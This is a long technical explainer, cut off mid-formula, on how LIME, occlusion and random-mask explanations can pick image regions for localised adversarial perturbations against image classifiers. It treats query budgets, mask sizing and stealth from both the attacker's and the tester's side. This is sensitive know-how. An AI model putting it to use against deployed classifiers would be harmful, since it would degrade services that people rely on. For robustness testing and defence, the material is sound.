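# Using LIME and other local explanations to localise adversarial perturbations in images

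## What it means to localise an adversarial perturbation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "stop sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks. An attacker can make these networks return a wrong label by altering a picture so slightly that a person would still give it the same label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the alteration an adversarial perturbation. Localising the perturbation means changing pixels in only one part of the picture.

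Attackers often perturb the part of an image on which the classifier's output seems to depend most. They find it with local explanation methods, which score the regions of an image by their contribution to a single prediction. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, does this by hiding patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and recording how the output changes. Attackers hope that a perturbation inside the high-scoring patches will be harder to see and take less computation to find. People who test a classifier's resistance to perturbations use the same technique.

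### The size of a perturbation

To a computer an image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel of a grey picture and three for each pixel of a colour one. Call the list x, scale its values to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and write f(x) for the label that the classifier returns. An adversarial example is a second image x + δ, where δ lists the change to each value, that meets three conditions:

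f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),  ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,  0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

An adversarial perturbation δ changes the label a classifier gives an image, while the size of δ stays within a limit ε and the result is still a valid image. *Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) states the problem this way but compares the new label with the true one, which is equivalent for any image the classifier originally labelled correctly. *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer, 2019) drops the fixed limit and looks for the smallest δ that changes the label. Both use the size of δ as a substitute for the condition that a person would still give the altered image its original label, which is much harder to write down.

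The subscript p selects the measure of size. L0 counts the changed pixels, or gives their share of the image. L2 is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Take a grey image of four pixels, with values 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and two ways of changing it:

| Change δ | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out: (0.025, 0.025, −0.025, 0.025) | 4 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
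| Concentrated: (0, 0.030, −0.040, 0) | 2 | 0.050 | 0.040 |

The two changes are equally large in L2, but the concentrated one is half the size of the other in L0 and 60% larger in L∞. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether localisation looks like a gain. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the source of a widely used attack, lists these three as the common measures and notes that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. Some later papers add scores meant to match it more closely, such as most apparent distortion (MAD), where a lower score means a less visible change.

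### Goals, access and queries

To describe an attack fully, security researchers write down a threat model as well as a size limit. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, can do and knows. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has a heading for each.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only with a label the attacker chose in advance. In one targeted attack, Göpfert and colleagues changed pixels inside a single blossom in a photograph that the network Inception-v3 had labelled "flower", and the network then labelled it "wolf spider". Targeted attacks are usually harder. In *SPARC*, Ho, Nguyen and Le (2026) ran a superpixel attack in both modes against Inception-v3. Its success rate, the share of correctly classified images on which an attack reaches its goal, was 99.6% untargeted and 65.7% targeted.

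An attacker with white-box access can read the network's weights and compute gradients, the derivatives that describe how the output responds to a small change in each input value. An attacker with black-box access sees only the network's outputs. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, described the black-box attacker as using the network as an "oracle", much as a codebreaker might choose messages and study their encryptions. Black-box access is score-based if the model returns class probabilities and label-only if it returns just the winning label. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, work with an intermediate case in which the model returns the winning label and its probability.

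A query consists of sending one image to the target model (the classifier under attack) and receiving one answer. Dai and colleagues note that online services often limit queries or charge for them. Making many queries may also expose the attacker.

Researchers disagree about what counts as black-box access. Xiang and colleagues call their attack black-box even though they assume the attacker also has a reference model, another classifier for the same task whose internals are open. Dai and colleagues class attacks that rely on a stand-in model as "grey-box", because they say building one presupposes some knowledge of the target's training data. Query totals for attacks with and without a reference model are not comparable, because computing a map of important regions on a reference model takes no queries to the target, while an attacker without one must query the target to get the map.

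### The mask

Localisation adds one object to the formula. A mask M is a list of ones and zeros, as long as x, with a one wherever the attacker may change the value. The localised adversarial example is

x + M ⊙ δ,

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so that every change outside the mask becomes zero. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, build this form into several standard attacks.

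Applying the mask (0, 1, 1, 0) to the spread-out change in the table leaves (0, 0.025, −0.025, 0), with an L0 of 2, an L2 of about 0.035 and an L∞ of 0.025. Masking a given perturbation can never raise any of these three measures, but removing half of the changes can undo the misclassification. To restore it, the attacker may have to change the two remaining pixels more, and could end up with the concentrated change in the table, which has no smaller an L2 and a higher L∞.

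The formula does not specify where M is one. Reddy and Gujral chose the centre of the picture. Göpfert and colleagues divided each picture into regions by colour and attacked the largest regions in turn. Neither method uses the classifier to choose the location. An explanation-guided attack instead starts from an importance map, which gives each pixel or region a score estimating how much the classifier's output depends on it. The attack then sets M to one wherever the score exceeds a threshold. Xiang and colleagues use the average of the map as the threshold.

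One argument for keeping a perturbation off the background uses a photograph of a husky. ResNet50, a standard image network, gives the label "Siberian husky" a probability of 51.82% on the whole picture and 66.04% when the background is removed. On the background alone, the probability drops to 0.26%, and the top label becomes "sulphur-crested cockatoo". The argument is that if the background doesn't contribute to the right answer, adding noise there is wasteful, because the noise takes queries to compute and is visible on smooth surfaces but has little effect on the label.

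This is weak evidence because it comes from one picture, and deleting a background is different from adding faint noise to it. Carefully computed noise can change a prediction even when it is added to a region that contributed nothing to that prediction while intact. Reddy and Gujral cite earlier work, LaVAN, in which small, visible patches of noise away from the main object misled networks.

Some classifiers also depend on the background. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one on 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. A mask drawn around the animal would leave out the pixels that matter to that classifier, so the region has to come from the model's behaviour rather than a person's idea of what the picture shows.

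### Three claims, and how each could fail

Papers on localised attacks typically claim that the change is less visible, that the search needs fewer queries, and that the attack still succeeds about as often as an unrestricted one.

A localised perturbation should be harder to see because it changes fewer pixels and leaves smooth backgrounds clean, but the remaining changes may have to be larger. Reddy and Gujral measured this on 50 pictures with projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that takes many small gradient steps. When they shrank the mask from the whole picture to the central quarter, the mean change per value fell by 70%, while the gap between the most positive and the most negative change nearly quadrupled. Results so far are mixed on whether viewers notice a few strong changes sooner than many faint ones. When Xiang and colleagues added a mask to an attack that estimates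 gradients, the average MAD score got worse on ResNet50 and better on Inception-v3.

Localising a perturbation can reduce the number of queries an attack needs. An attacker without gradients can estimate them by nudging each value up and then down, which takes two queries per value, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Leaving out half of them halves the number of queries. In the ResNet50 test by Xiang and colleagues, who also saved queries by nudging pixels in groups, the mask cut the average from 35,770 queries to 19,124. But their map came from a reference model and so required no queries to the target. LIME needs one query for every partly hidden copy of the image, and if a stable map takes thousands of copies, the explanation may use more queries than it saves. A map can take far fewer queries than that. Ho and colleagues, who use a related method, report an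 average of 72 queries for their untargeted attack, including those used to make the map.

A mask can lower the success rate of a perfect search but never raise it, because every perturbation that fits inside the mask was already available without it. In the PGD runs of Reddy and Gujral, the success rate was 100% with a mask over three quarters of the picture, 84% with half and 36% with a quarter. Their masks sat in the centre whatever the picture contained, so a mask that follows an explanation may reduce the success rate less.

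Real searches are far from perfect, and a mask can help by keeping them out of unproductive areas. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues on Inception-v3, random search succeeded on 83.66% of pictures when it covered the whole image and on 86.83% when it was confined to the mask. With their gradient-estimating attack on ResNet50, the mask slightly lowered the success rate, from 100% to 98.04%. A classifier that withstands a localised attack may still fail under an unrestricted one, so a low success rate inside a mask is poor evidence of robustness.

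### From saliency maps to model-agnostic explanations

Using a map to choose which pixels to perturb goes back to a paper by Papernot and colleagues, which appeared online in 2015 and at a conference in 2016. They began by training a toy network with two inputs to compute the logical AND. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raised the output from 0.11 to 0.95. A change of that size had very little effect when either input was close to 0. The network was therefore more sensitive to changes at some input values than at others, and its derivatives showed where.

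For a classifier with one output Fⱼ per class, they computed the derivative of every output with respect to every input value. From these they built a score for each value xᵢ and each target class t:

S(i) = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|,

with S(i) set to zero if raising xᵢ would lower the target class or raise the sum of the others. A high score belongs to a pixel whose brightening pushes the target class up and the rest down. The attack changes the best-scoring pixels, recomputes the map, and repeats until the label becomes the target or the allowance of changed pixels runs out. Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so in practice the attack scores pixels in pairs, where one can make up for a small defect in the other.

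On MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, this saliency map attack produced the chosen wrong digit 97.10% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. The perturbation is small only when measured by L0, the number of pixels changed. The version that brightens pixels sets each chosen pixel to full intensity, and the chosen pixels need not form a connected region.

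The attack also needs white-box access, a requirement that much of the later work aims to remove. Class activation mapping (CAM) and its successor Grad-CAM produce coarser maps that cover whole regions, but they too require a network's internals. Xiang and colleagues therefore ran Grad-CAM on a reference model and applied the map to the target, having observed that the maps of different networks overlap considerably. Dai and colleagues instead used a salient-object map, which marks what stands out in the picture and can be computed from the picture alone. On the snow classifier, such a map would presumably mark the animal rather than the snow that the classifier relies on.

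Model-agnostic explanations avoid both compromises. LIME and similar methods need only the target model's outputs, so they work with black-box access, and the resulting map describes the target itself. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to help people decide whether to trust a classifier. Ho and colleagues used the same general idea for an attack, averaging the model's scores over many random masks to decide which superpixels to perturb.

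Reddy and Gujral list robustness testing and security evaluation among the purposes of localised noise, along with evading detection. Defenders use explanations to find perturbations already in an image. If an explanation finds the region behind a prediction, then on an adversarial example it should find the region that the attacker changed. Göpfert and colleagues tested this on 608 localised adversarial examples made from their own photographs. LIME recovered the attacked regions better than two gradient-based maps did, although its explanations also included unaltered pixels.

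## Scoring regions by hiding them: LIME, occlusion and random masks

LIME, occlusion and random masking all estimate a region's importance by hiding it and checking how the target model's output changes. Unlike Grad-CAM, they need only black-box access. The three methods differ in how many regions they hide at once and in how they combine the results, so they can lead to different choices of which regions to mask in the same image.

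From here on, f(x) is the probability the target model gives the original label, rather than the label itself. With label-only access, a tester can set f(x) to 1 when the model returns the original label and to 0 otherwise. Ribeiro and colleagues allow for this in LIME, but a 0 or 1 carries less information than a probability.

The first step is usually to segment the picture into superpixels. QuickShift, the default algorithm in the LIME library, treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups the pixels around the densest spots. SLIC, a common alternative, applies k-means clustering to colour and position and produces more compact superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, found that QuickShift divided their ImageNet test photographs into about 60 superpixels on average.

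### Hiding one region at a time

Occlusion hides a single superpixel S, leaves the rest of the picture intact, and records how far the probability falls:

φ(S) = f(x) − f(x without S).

A positive score means the region supported the label, and a negative score means it counted against it. A picture with d superpixels takes d + 1 queries, one for the intact picture and one for each hidden region, or 61 for a typical photograph. The method involves no random draws, so a second run with the same segmentation and fill gives the same map. Ho and colleagues define a superpixel's importance this way in their attack, alongside their random masks.

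Occlusion's weakness is that it hides only one region at a time. If two regions carry the same evidence, hiding either one leaves the other visible, so both can score zero.

### Fitting LIME's linear surrogate

LIME hides many superpixels at once and uses regression to separate their effects. In the standard library, the procedure for images has seven steps:

1. Segment the picture into d superpixels.
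2. Draw n random vectors z₁, …, zₙ. Each has d entries, and each entry is 1 (show this superpixel) or 0 (hide it) with equal probability.
3. For each vector, make a copy of the picture and fill every hidden superpixel with a baseline, by default its own mean colour.
4. Send the copies to the target model and record the probabilities y₁, …, yₙ.
5. Give each copy a weight πᵢ that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
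6. Fit a linear surrogate, a weighted sum with one coefficient βⱼ per superpixel, by ridge regression.
7. Rank the superpixels by coefficient and keep the highest positive ones, usually five.

The regression in step 6 looks for the coefficients that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ‖β‖².

The first term is the surrogate's weighted squared error. The second is a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero and limits overfitting. By default, n is 1,000 and λ is 1. Garreau and Mardaoui argue that the penalty is small enough to ignore with that many samples and around 100 superpixels or fewer.

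The weight depends only on the share t of superpixels that a copy hides. The library measures the cosine distance between z and the vector of all ones, which works out at 1 − √(1 − t), and sets

πᵢ = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²),

where ν, the kernel width, is 0.25 by default. A copy with a tenth of its superpixels hidden gets a weight of 0.98, one with half hidden gets 0.50, and one with nine tenths hidden gets 0.02. But step 2 hides each superpixel with probability one half, so nearly every copy of a 60-superpixel picture has between 22 and 38 of them hidden. LIME calls its explanations local, yet with these settings they describe how the model behaves when about half the picture is missing.

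LIME needs n queries, regardless of the number of superpixels. The default is 1,000, about 16 times as many as occlusion needs on a typical photograph.

The library also differs from the method Ribeiro and colleagues first published. They randomly chose both how many superpixels to leave visible and which ones, greyed out the rest, and used lasso regression to select a fixed number of superpixels before fitting the final weights. If a paper reports using "LIME" without giving its settings, readers therefore can't tell which procedure was used.

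### Averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced a method that needs neither a segmentation nor a regression, called RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation). It starts from a coarse grid, switches cells off at random, enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, and shifts it by a random amount. The result is a mask M with soft edges, whose values lie between 0 and 1. RISE multiplies the picture by the mask, which darkens the hidden parts, and sends it to the model. After many masks, the score of pixel i is

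aᵢ = E[f(x ⊙ M) · Mᵢ] / E[Mᵢ],

where E is the average over masks. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, give a simpler reading. If every mask value were exactly 0 or 1, aᵢ would be the mean probability over the masks that keep pixel i visible.

RISE takes one query per mask. The tester chooses how many masks to use, and fewer masks give a noisier map. Ho and colleagues adapted the method to switch whole superpixels on and off, which makes it very similar to LIME.

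### When one region can stand in for another

A small example shows how far the three methods can disagree. Suppose a photograph contains two cats, in superpixels A and B, and the model recognises the label as long as it can see at least one of them:

f = 0.1 + 0.8 · (A or B).

The probability is 0.9 if either cat is visible and 0.1 if both are hidden. Hiding any other superpixel, such as a patch of carpet C, does not change the probability.

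Hiding A leaves the probability at 0.9, so occlusion gives A a score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. B and the carpet also score 0, so an attacker who relied on this map would have no reason to choose the cats over the carpet.

Here LIME fits its linear surrogate to random copies with equal weights. When A is visible, the probability is always 0.9. When A is hidden, B is visible half the time, so the probability averages 0.5. The coefficient of A is the difference, 0.4. B has the same coefficient, and the carpet's is 0. RISE gives A and B a score of 0.9 each and the carpet 0.7, the average probability over all copies.

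The opposite case is a model that needs both regions, such as the two halves of a single face: f = 0.1 + 0.8 · (A and B). The scores for both models are:

| Method | "A or B": region A | "A or B": carpet C | "A and B": region A | "A and B": carpet C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| RISE on superpixels | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Unweighted LIME finds the right regions in both cases but doesn't distinguish between the cases. The difference matters to an attacker, who would have to disrupt both regions in the first case but only one in the second. Occlusion separates the two cases sharply but misses the cats altogether. Running both methods would take only 61 more queries than LIME alone on a typical photograph. A region with a high LIME coefficient and an occlusion score near zero probably has a substitute elsewhere in the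 picture.

Weighting the copies by closeness moves LIME towards occlusion. Suppose the weighting has the same effect as showing each superpixel with probability q instead of one half. The coefficient of A is then 0.8(1 − q) in the "or" case and 0.8q in the "and" case. At q = 0.9 these are 0.08 and 0.72, and as q approaches 1 they approach the occlusion scores of 0 and 0.8. The library's default weighting is much weaker. For 60 superpixels, q is about 0.51, which lowers each cat's score only from 0.40 to about 0.39.

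The example also shows the limits of a linear surrogate. With equal weights, the best linear fit to the "or" model predicts an impossible probability of 1.1 for the intact picture and accounts for only two thirds of the variation in the answers (R² = 0.67). Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this limit for models that are strongly non-linear near the picture. They also pointed out that superpixels cannot explain behaviour that has no location in the image, such as a model labelling sepia-toned photographs "retro".

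### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows. When the kernel is wide, so that all copies count about equally, the coefficient of superpixel j tends to

βⱼ = 2 (E[f | zⱼ = 1] − E[f]).

This is twice the gap between the average probability when superpixel j is visible and the average over all copies. For the cats it gives 2(0.9 − 0.7) = 0.4, as before. The first average in the formula is the RISE score for masks that show each superpixel half the time. With enough samples, unweighted LIME and RISE on superpixels therefore rank the regions in the same order, so a mask made from the top few regions is nearly the same with either method.

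The number of samples proven to guarantee a given accuracy grows with d⁷ and with e raised to the power 4/ν². At the default width the second factor alone is e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷, so the bound is too large to help a tester choose a sample size. In practice the coefficients settle with far fewer samples, but a tester can only find out how many are enough by measuring.

Garreau and Mardaoui also worked out the limit for two simple kinds of model. The first returns 1 if the pixels in a fixed shape are bright and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel correctly gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. If the segmentation splits the shape among p superpixels, their wide-kernel formula gives each one 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. (The text of the paper gives 1/2ᵖ, which would contradict the result for a single superpixel.) A shape cut into four pieces therefore gets 0.125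 per piece, for a total of half the uncut shape's coefficient. A segmentation that is too fine can therefore lower a decisive object's ranking by dividing it.

The second model is linear: it multiplies each pixel value by a fixed number λᵤ and adds up the results. The coefficient of a superpixel is then the sum of

λᵤ × (pixel value − fill value)

over its pixels. If the fill matches what was there, the superpixel scores zero however much the model depends on it. When Garreau and Mardaoui used black fill on a handwritten digit, a region of black background got a coefficient of 0 although the model gave its pixels large multipliers. An attacker could still have changed the output by brightening those pixels. The default fill has a similar blind spot. If a model simply adds up the brightness of a patch, replacing the patch with its mean colour leaves the sum unchanged, and LIME scores it zero.

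For real networks there is no such formula, but Garreau and Mardaoui found an approximation. They compared LIME with integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. Integrated gradients is a white-box method that averages the model's gradients along a path from the filled picture to the original. For small networks the two methods picked nearly the same regions. For Inception-v3 their top five superpixels had a Jaccard index (the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in the two lists) of 0.35, well above the 0.05 expected by chance. This means that two or three of the five superpixels were shared. The gradient method needed 20 gradient evaluations where LIME needed 1,000 queries, so a tester with white-box access can get a rough substitute for LIME with much less computation.

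### Number and shape of the regions

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured how much the segmentation matters. They trained ResNet-50 to classify scanned documents and ran LIME repeatedly on the same pictures, changing only the random draws. They compared the runs' rankings by Spearman correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The table also gives the surrogate's R².

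| Segmentation | Agreement between runs | R² of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| QuickShift | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Boxes around text | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes plus 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 |
| Text boxes plus 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

Telnoff and colleagues' better results seem to come from using fewer regions, though they attribute them to regions that follow the document's layout. Their most stable segmentation was a plain grid of 16 cells, which ignores the layout, and adding finer grids to the text boxes made the rankings steadily less stable. Agreement also fell as the number of segments in a picture rose. More regions mean more coefficients to estimate from the same number of model outputs, and more regions that hardly matter, whose order is mostly noise.

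A coarse grid makes the map more stable, but the mask localises a perturbation less precisely. Each cell of a 4 × 4 grid covers more than 6% of the image, so a mask of five cells covers nearly a third of it.

Unsuitable superpixels can also hide the decisive region. Many documents in the dataset carry identification codes that give away their class, and earlier studies had shown that classifiers rely on them. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC, the code reached the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues explain that SLIC merges the small code with the background around it, which dilutes its score. The comparison is small and covers only documents where the text boxes had already found the code, so it can't show how often text boxes miss something that SLIC would find. Still,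 a mask built from the top five regions could leave out the one the model relies on most.

### What fills the hidden regions

The choice of fill matters because the model reacts to whatever replaces the region. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight fills on a photograph labelled "band-aid", including black, the mean colour of the superpixel or of the whole picture, and the colours of neighbouring superpixels. LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of them. They say a flat fill can fail because its colour is close to the original or because the outline of the superpixel still reveals what was there.

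Their alternative, called LILI, hides regions with an inpainting model, a network that fills a gap with plausible background. In one photograph, however, the network rebuilt three rose hips it was supposed to hide, working from thin slivers left at the edge of the gap. Widening the gap by a few pixels prevented this. On the "band-aid" picture, LILI ranked the band-aid first.

Over 100 photographs, LILI also did better than LIME on a score that improves when a map picks a small area from which the model still recognises the label. The best version of LILI averaged −1.82 and LIME averaged −1.63 (lower is better). An explanation took about 12 seconds with LILI and 4 with LIME. The inpainting runs on the tester's own computer, so it doesn't add any queries to the target.

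Inpainting the hidden regions didn't make the map more stable than filling them with a flat colour. Lindl and colleagues computed ten explanations per photograph on a fixed segmentation and measured how consistently the runs ranked the ten strongest superpixels, using Kendall's W, where 1 is complete agreement. LIME scored 0.889, LILI 0.852, and LIME-G, an older inpainting variant, 0.723. An inpainted patch changes depending on which neighbours are hidden with it, while a flat fill always looks the same. LIME was the most stable of the three but still got the band-aid wrong every time, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that a map is right.

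### Kernel width and "default LIME"

The kernel width determines how quickly a copy loses weight as more of it is hidden, but its value can be interpreted only alongside the distance measure used. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, traced LIME's instability to a width that is too small. In their analysis the weight is exp(−h/σ²), where h is the number of hidden superpixels and σ is the width. At σ = 0.25, each hidden superpixel multiplies the weight by about one ten-millionth, so a copy with 10 of 20 superpixels hidden has a weight near 10⁻⁷⁰. With weights this small, the error term in the regression nearly vanishes and the penalty pushes every coefficient towards zero.

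That argument holds for the distance they assume, but not for the cosine distance, which Garreau and Mardaoui give as the library's default. With cosine distance, the same half-hidden copy has a weight of 0.50 at the same nominal width.

Defaults also differ between packages. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the original LIME library, uses a width of 25 and 5,000 samples. If it keeps the cosine distance, every copy gets a weight above 0.999, so the weighting has no practical effect. Xplique, from DEEL-AI, uses a Euclidean distance, a width of 45 and 150 samples. A published attack that used "LIME with default settings" could therefore have made 150, 1,000 or 5,000 queries for each map.

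### How much the maps vary, and attempts to steady them

Tan and colleagues measured LIME's instability on 100 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50. They ran LIME with ten random seeds and compared the 20 highest-scoring superpixels from each run. At a kernel width of 0.25, the Jaccard index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, so two runs shared only 11 or 12 of their top 20. If a picture has 60 superpixels, two sets of 20 chosen at random would share about 7 on average.

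This looks much worse than the 0.889 that Lindl and colleagues report for LIME, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88, but the two studies measured different things. Lindl and colleagues checked the order of the ten superpixels with the largest average coefficients, which are the easiest to tell apart. Tan and colleagues checked which superpixels made the top 20, where many candidates have similar, small coefficients. The choice of distance may also explain part of the gap. The Jaccard index is closer to what an attacker needs, because a mask depends on which regions it contains and not on their order. Together, the results suggest that LIME can identify a few strong regions fairly reliably but becomes erratic over a longer list.

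GLIME, the variant that Tan and colleagues propose, builds closeness into the sampling. Instead of hiding half the superpixels and then discounting most of the copies, its binomial version shows each superpixel with probability

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

and gives every copy the same weight. With unlimited samples it converges to the same coefficients as LIME with their weighting. Tan and colleagues report stable maps from 200 to 400 samples at a width of 0.25, where LIME was still unstable at 2,000.

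Unless the implementation departs from the formula, the stability at a width of σ = 0.25 is little evidence of the map's quality. At that width, the formula gives a chance of about one in nine million of hiding any given superpixel, so for a picture with 60 superpixels, all 400 samples would almost always be copies of the intact picture. A regression on identical copies gives every superpixel the same score, which is perfectly stable but contains no information. Setting σ = 1 avoids this problem because it hides each superpixel about 27% of the time. Tan and colleagues found that the method needed fewer samples than LIME at the wider settings too, although the advantage shrank as the width grew.

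A second version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the picture instead of hiding parts of it, and it also gave stable maps with 200 to 400 samples. It needs no fill colour, and the noise looks more like an adversarial perturbation than a blanked-out patch does.

Other variants change what the samples contain. *A Faithful and Stable Explanation Method for Image Classification* (2025) replaces superpixels with visual concepts extracted from images and claims better stability and fidelity than LIME on every measure it used. In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) fit their surrogate to pairs of adversarial examples on either side of the model's decision boundary. Their method had the highest fidelity in 16 of 18 set-ups and the best stability in 12, but they tested it only on tabular data. It also has to run many attacks before it can produce an explanation, which would defeat the purpose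 of using the explanation to make an attack more efficient.

Taking more samples is the most direct way to make a map less noisy, but each sample uses a query, and an attacker with limited queries has a reason to take as few as possible. The untargeted attack by Ho and colleagues uses an average of 72 queries, including those for the map, so the map itself must take fewer. In the two-cat example, with 50 random masks, the formula they use has a standard error of about 0.15 on the difference between a cat and a patch of carpet, while the true difference is 0.2. A patch of carpet would therefore outscore a cat about one time in ten. In a picture with 58 irrelevant superpixels, five or six of them would rank above that cat on average.

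Much of this noise arises because the formula divides by the expected number of masks that keep a superpixel, so a superpixel that happened to be visible more often gets a higher score. Dividing by the actual number removes that source of error without extra queries. With 1,000 masks the standard error falls to about 0.03, and the cats stand out clearly either way.

### Signs that a map is too unstable to use

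The clearest sign that a mask is unreliable is that it changes when only the random seed changes. A tester can check for this without querying the model again by splitting the recorded outputs into two halves, fitting a surrogate to each, and comparing the regions they select. Each half is noisier than the full set, so this test tends to understate the mask's stability. The tester also needs to compare the overlap with what random selection would give, which depends on how many regions are selected. A Jaccard index of 0.2 is about what random selection would give for 20 regions out of 60, but more than four times what it would give for 5 out of 60.

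Problems often arise at the cutoff for including regions in the mask. If the coefficients of the last region included and the first one left out differ by less than they vary between runs, the choice of which one to perturb is effectively random. A shorter list that ends at a clear gap in the coefficients is safer than a fixed number of regions.

Coefficients that are all close to zero or nearly equal suggest that the regression had too little information, because the weights were tiny or the copies hardly differed. An R² near zero suggests a similar problem. But R² is a poor guide to stability, since SLIC had a lower R² than QuickShift on the scanned documents and much better agreement between runs.

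A map can also be identical on every run and still depend on an arbitrary setting. If the top regions move elsewhere in the picture when the tester switches from a mean-colour fill to a black one, or from QuickShift to a grid, the map reflects those choices at least as much as it reflects the model. Each comparison needs a new set of queries, so it makes sense to try it on a few pictures before running an attack on thousands.

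Two more queries can reveal a map that has missed the evidence altogether. The tester hides all the selected regions at once in the first query, and an equally large set of low-scoring regions in the second. If the first query doesn't lower the probability more than the second, the mask is in the wrong place or the model can use other evidence. In the example with two cats, hiding A and B together lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, a drop that the 61 occlusion queries would not have revealed.

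## Perturbing inside the region with estimated gradients

An importance map shows an attacker which regions matter, but not whether to make their pixels brighter or darker. An attack needs both a mask and a direction of change for each value inside it. An attacker with white-box access can get the direction from the gradient, while one with black-box access has to estimate the gradient from queries.

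The scores in a saliency map are a poor replacement for the gradient. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used several kinds of map to make adversarial examples on reference models, then tested them on other networks. The success rate was 20–35% with RISE maps and 45–87% with integrated gradients. A likely reason is that a RISE score is never negative, so an attacker can't tell from it which way to push a pixel.

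### From map to mask

A simple rule is to keep the k superpixels with the highest scores. With LIME, k is usually five, and five superpixels out of 60 cover about 8% of an image on average. The rule keeps five superpixels even when only two matter, or when twenty do.

The alternative is to threshold the map, for example at its mean, as Xiang and colleagues do. The size of the mask then depends on how the scores are distributed. With ten regions of equal size, if one scores 0.9 and the others 0.1, the mean is 0.18 and the mask contains one region. If the scores rise evenly from 0.1 to 1.0, the mean is 0.55 and the mask contains five.

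A mean threshold suits LIME less well, because many LIME coefficients scatter around zero. Suppose two superpixels out of 60 have a coefficient of 0.4, while the other 58 are irrelevant and have coefficients that differ from zero only by random errors of about 0.03. The mean coefficient is then about 0.013, and about 19 of the irrelevant superpixels would exceed it by chance.

Both rules also leave out regions with strongly negative coefficients, although strengthening the evidence in them could change the label. Ranking by absolute value would include them.

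How large the mask should be depends on how the gradient is distributed. Suppose the model is roughly linear near the picture and the attacker knows the gradient g exactly. Changing every value in the mask by ε, in whichever direction lowers f, reduces f by

ε × Σ |gᵢ|, summed over the mask.

If the mask contains a share s of the total over the whole picture, the attacker needs changes of ε/s to achieve the same reduction. If the mask covers a share a of the picture, the L2 size of the perturbation is multiplied by √a/s.

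For example, suppose a mask covers a quarter of the picture and the derivatives are three times as large inside it as outside. The mask then contains half of the summed absolute derivatives, so the changes must be twice as strong to have the same effect as changing the whole picture. The L2 size stays the same, and the average change per value over the whole picture halves. A quarter chosen without regard to the gradient would need changes four times as strong, and the L2 size would double. If the mask is too small, the changes therefore become conspicuous or reach the allowed ε before the label changes.

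Many attacks change every pixel in the mask by the same magnitude, so a mask that is too large wastes changes and queries on pixels with little influence. Dai and colleagues therefore argue for searching for a smaller, more salient area within the object.

Some attacks don't fix the region's size in advance. ECLIPSE, the attack in *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025), starts with the whole picture and raises the threshold by 0.01 at each step, up to 0.5, so the mask shrinks around the highest scores. To keep a bad map from trapping the search, ECLIPSE returns to the whole picture if the mask falls below a minimum area or if ECLIPSE has already sampled more than three quarters of the values inside it.

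*MS-GAGA* (2025), an attack that perturbs AI-generated images, replaces the ones and zeros with continuous weights. It multiplies each step by the absolute gradient of a reference model at the original picture, so a value with ten times the gradient moves ten times as far. This removes the arbitrary cutoff between the last region included and the first excluded. But the formula doesn't rescale the weights, so unless the implementation does, the length of the step depends on how large the gradients are.

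### Estimating the gradient one value at a time

The finite-difference method nudges one value up and down by a small amount h and compares the two outputs:

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

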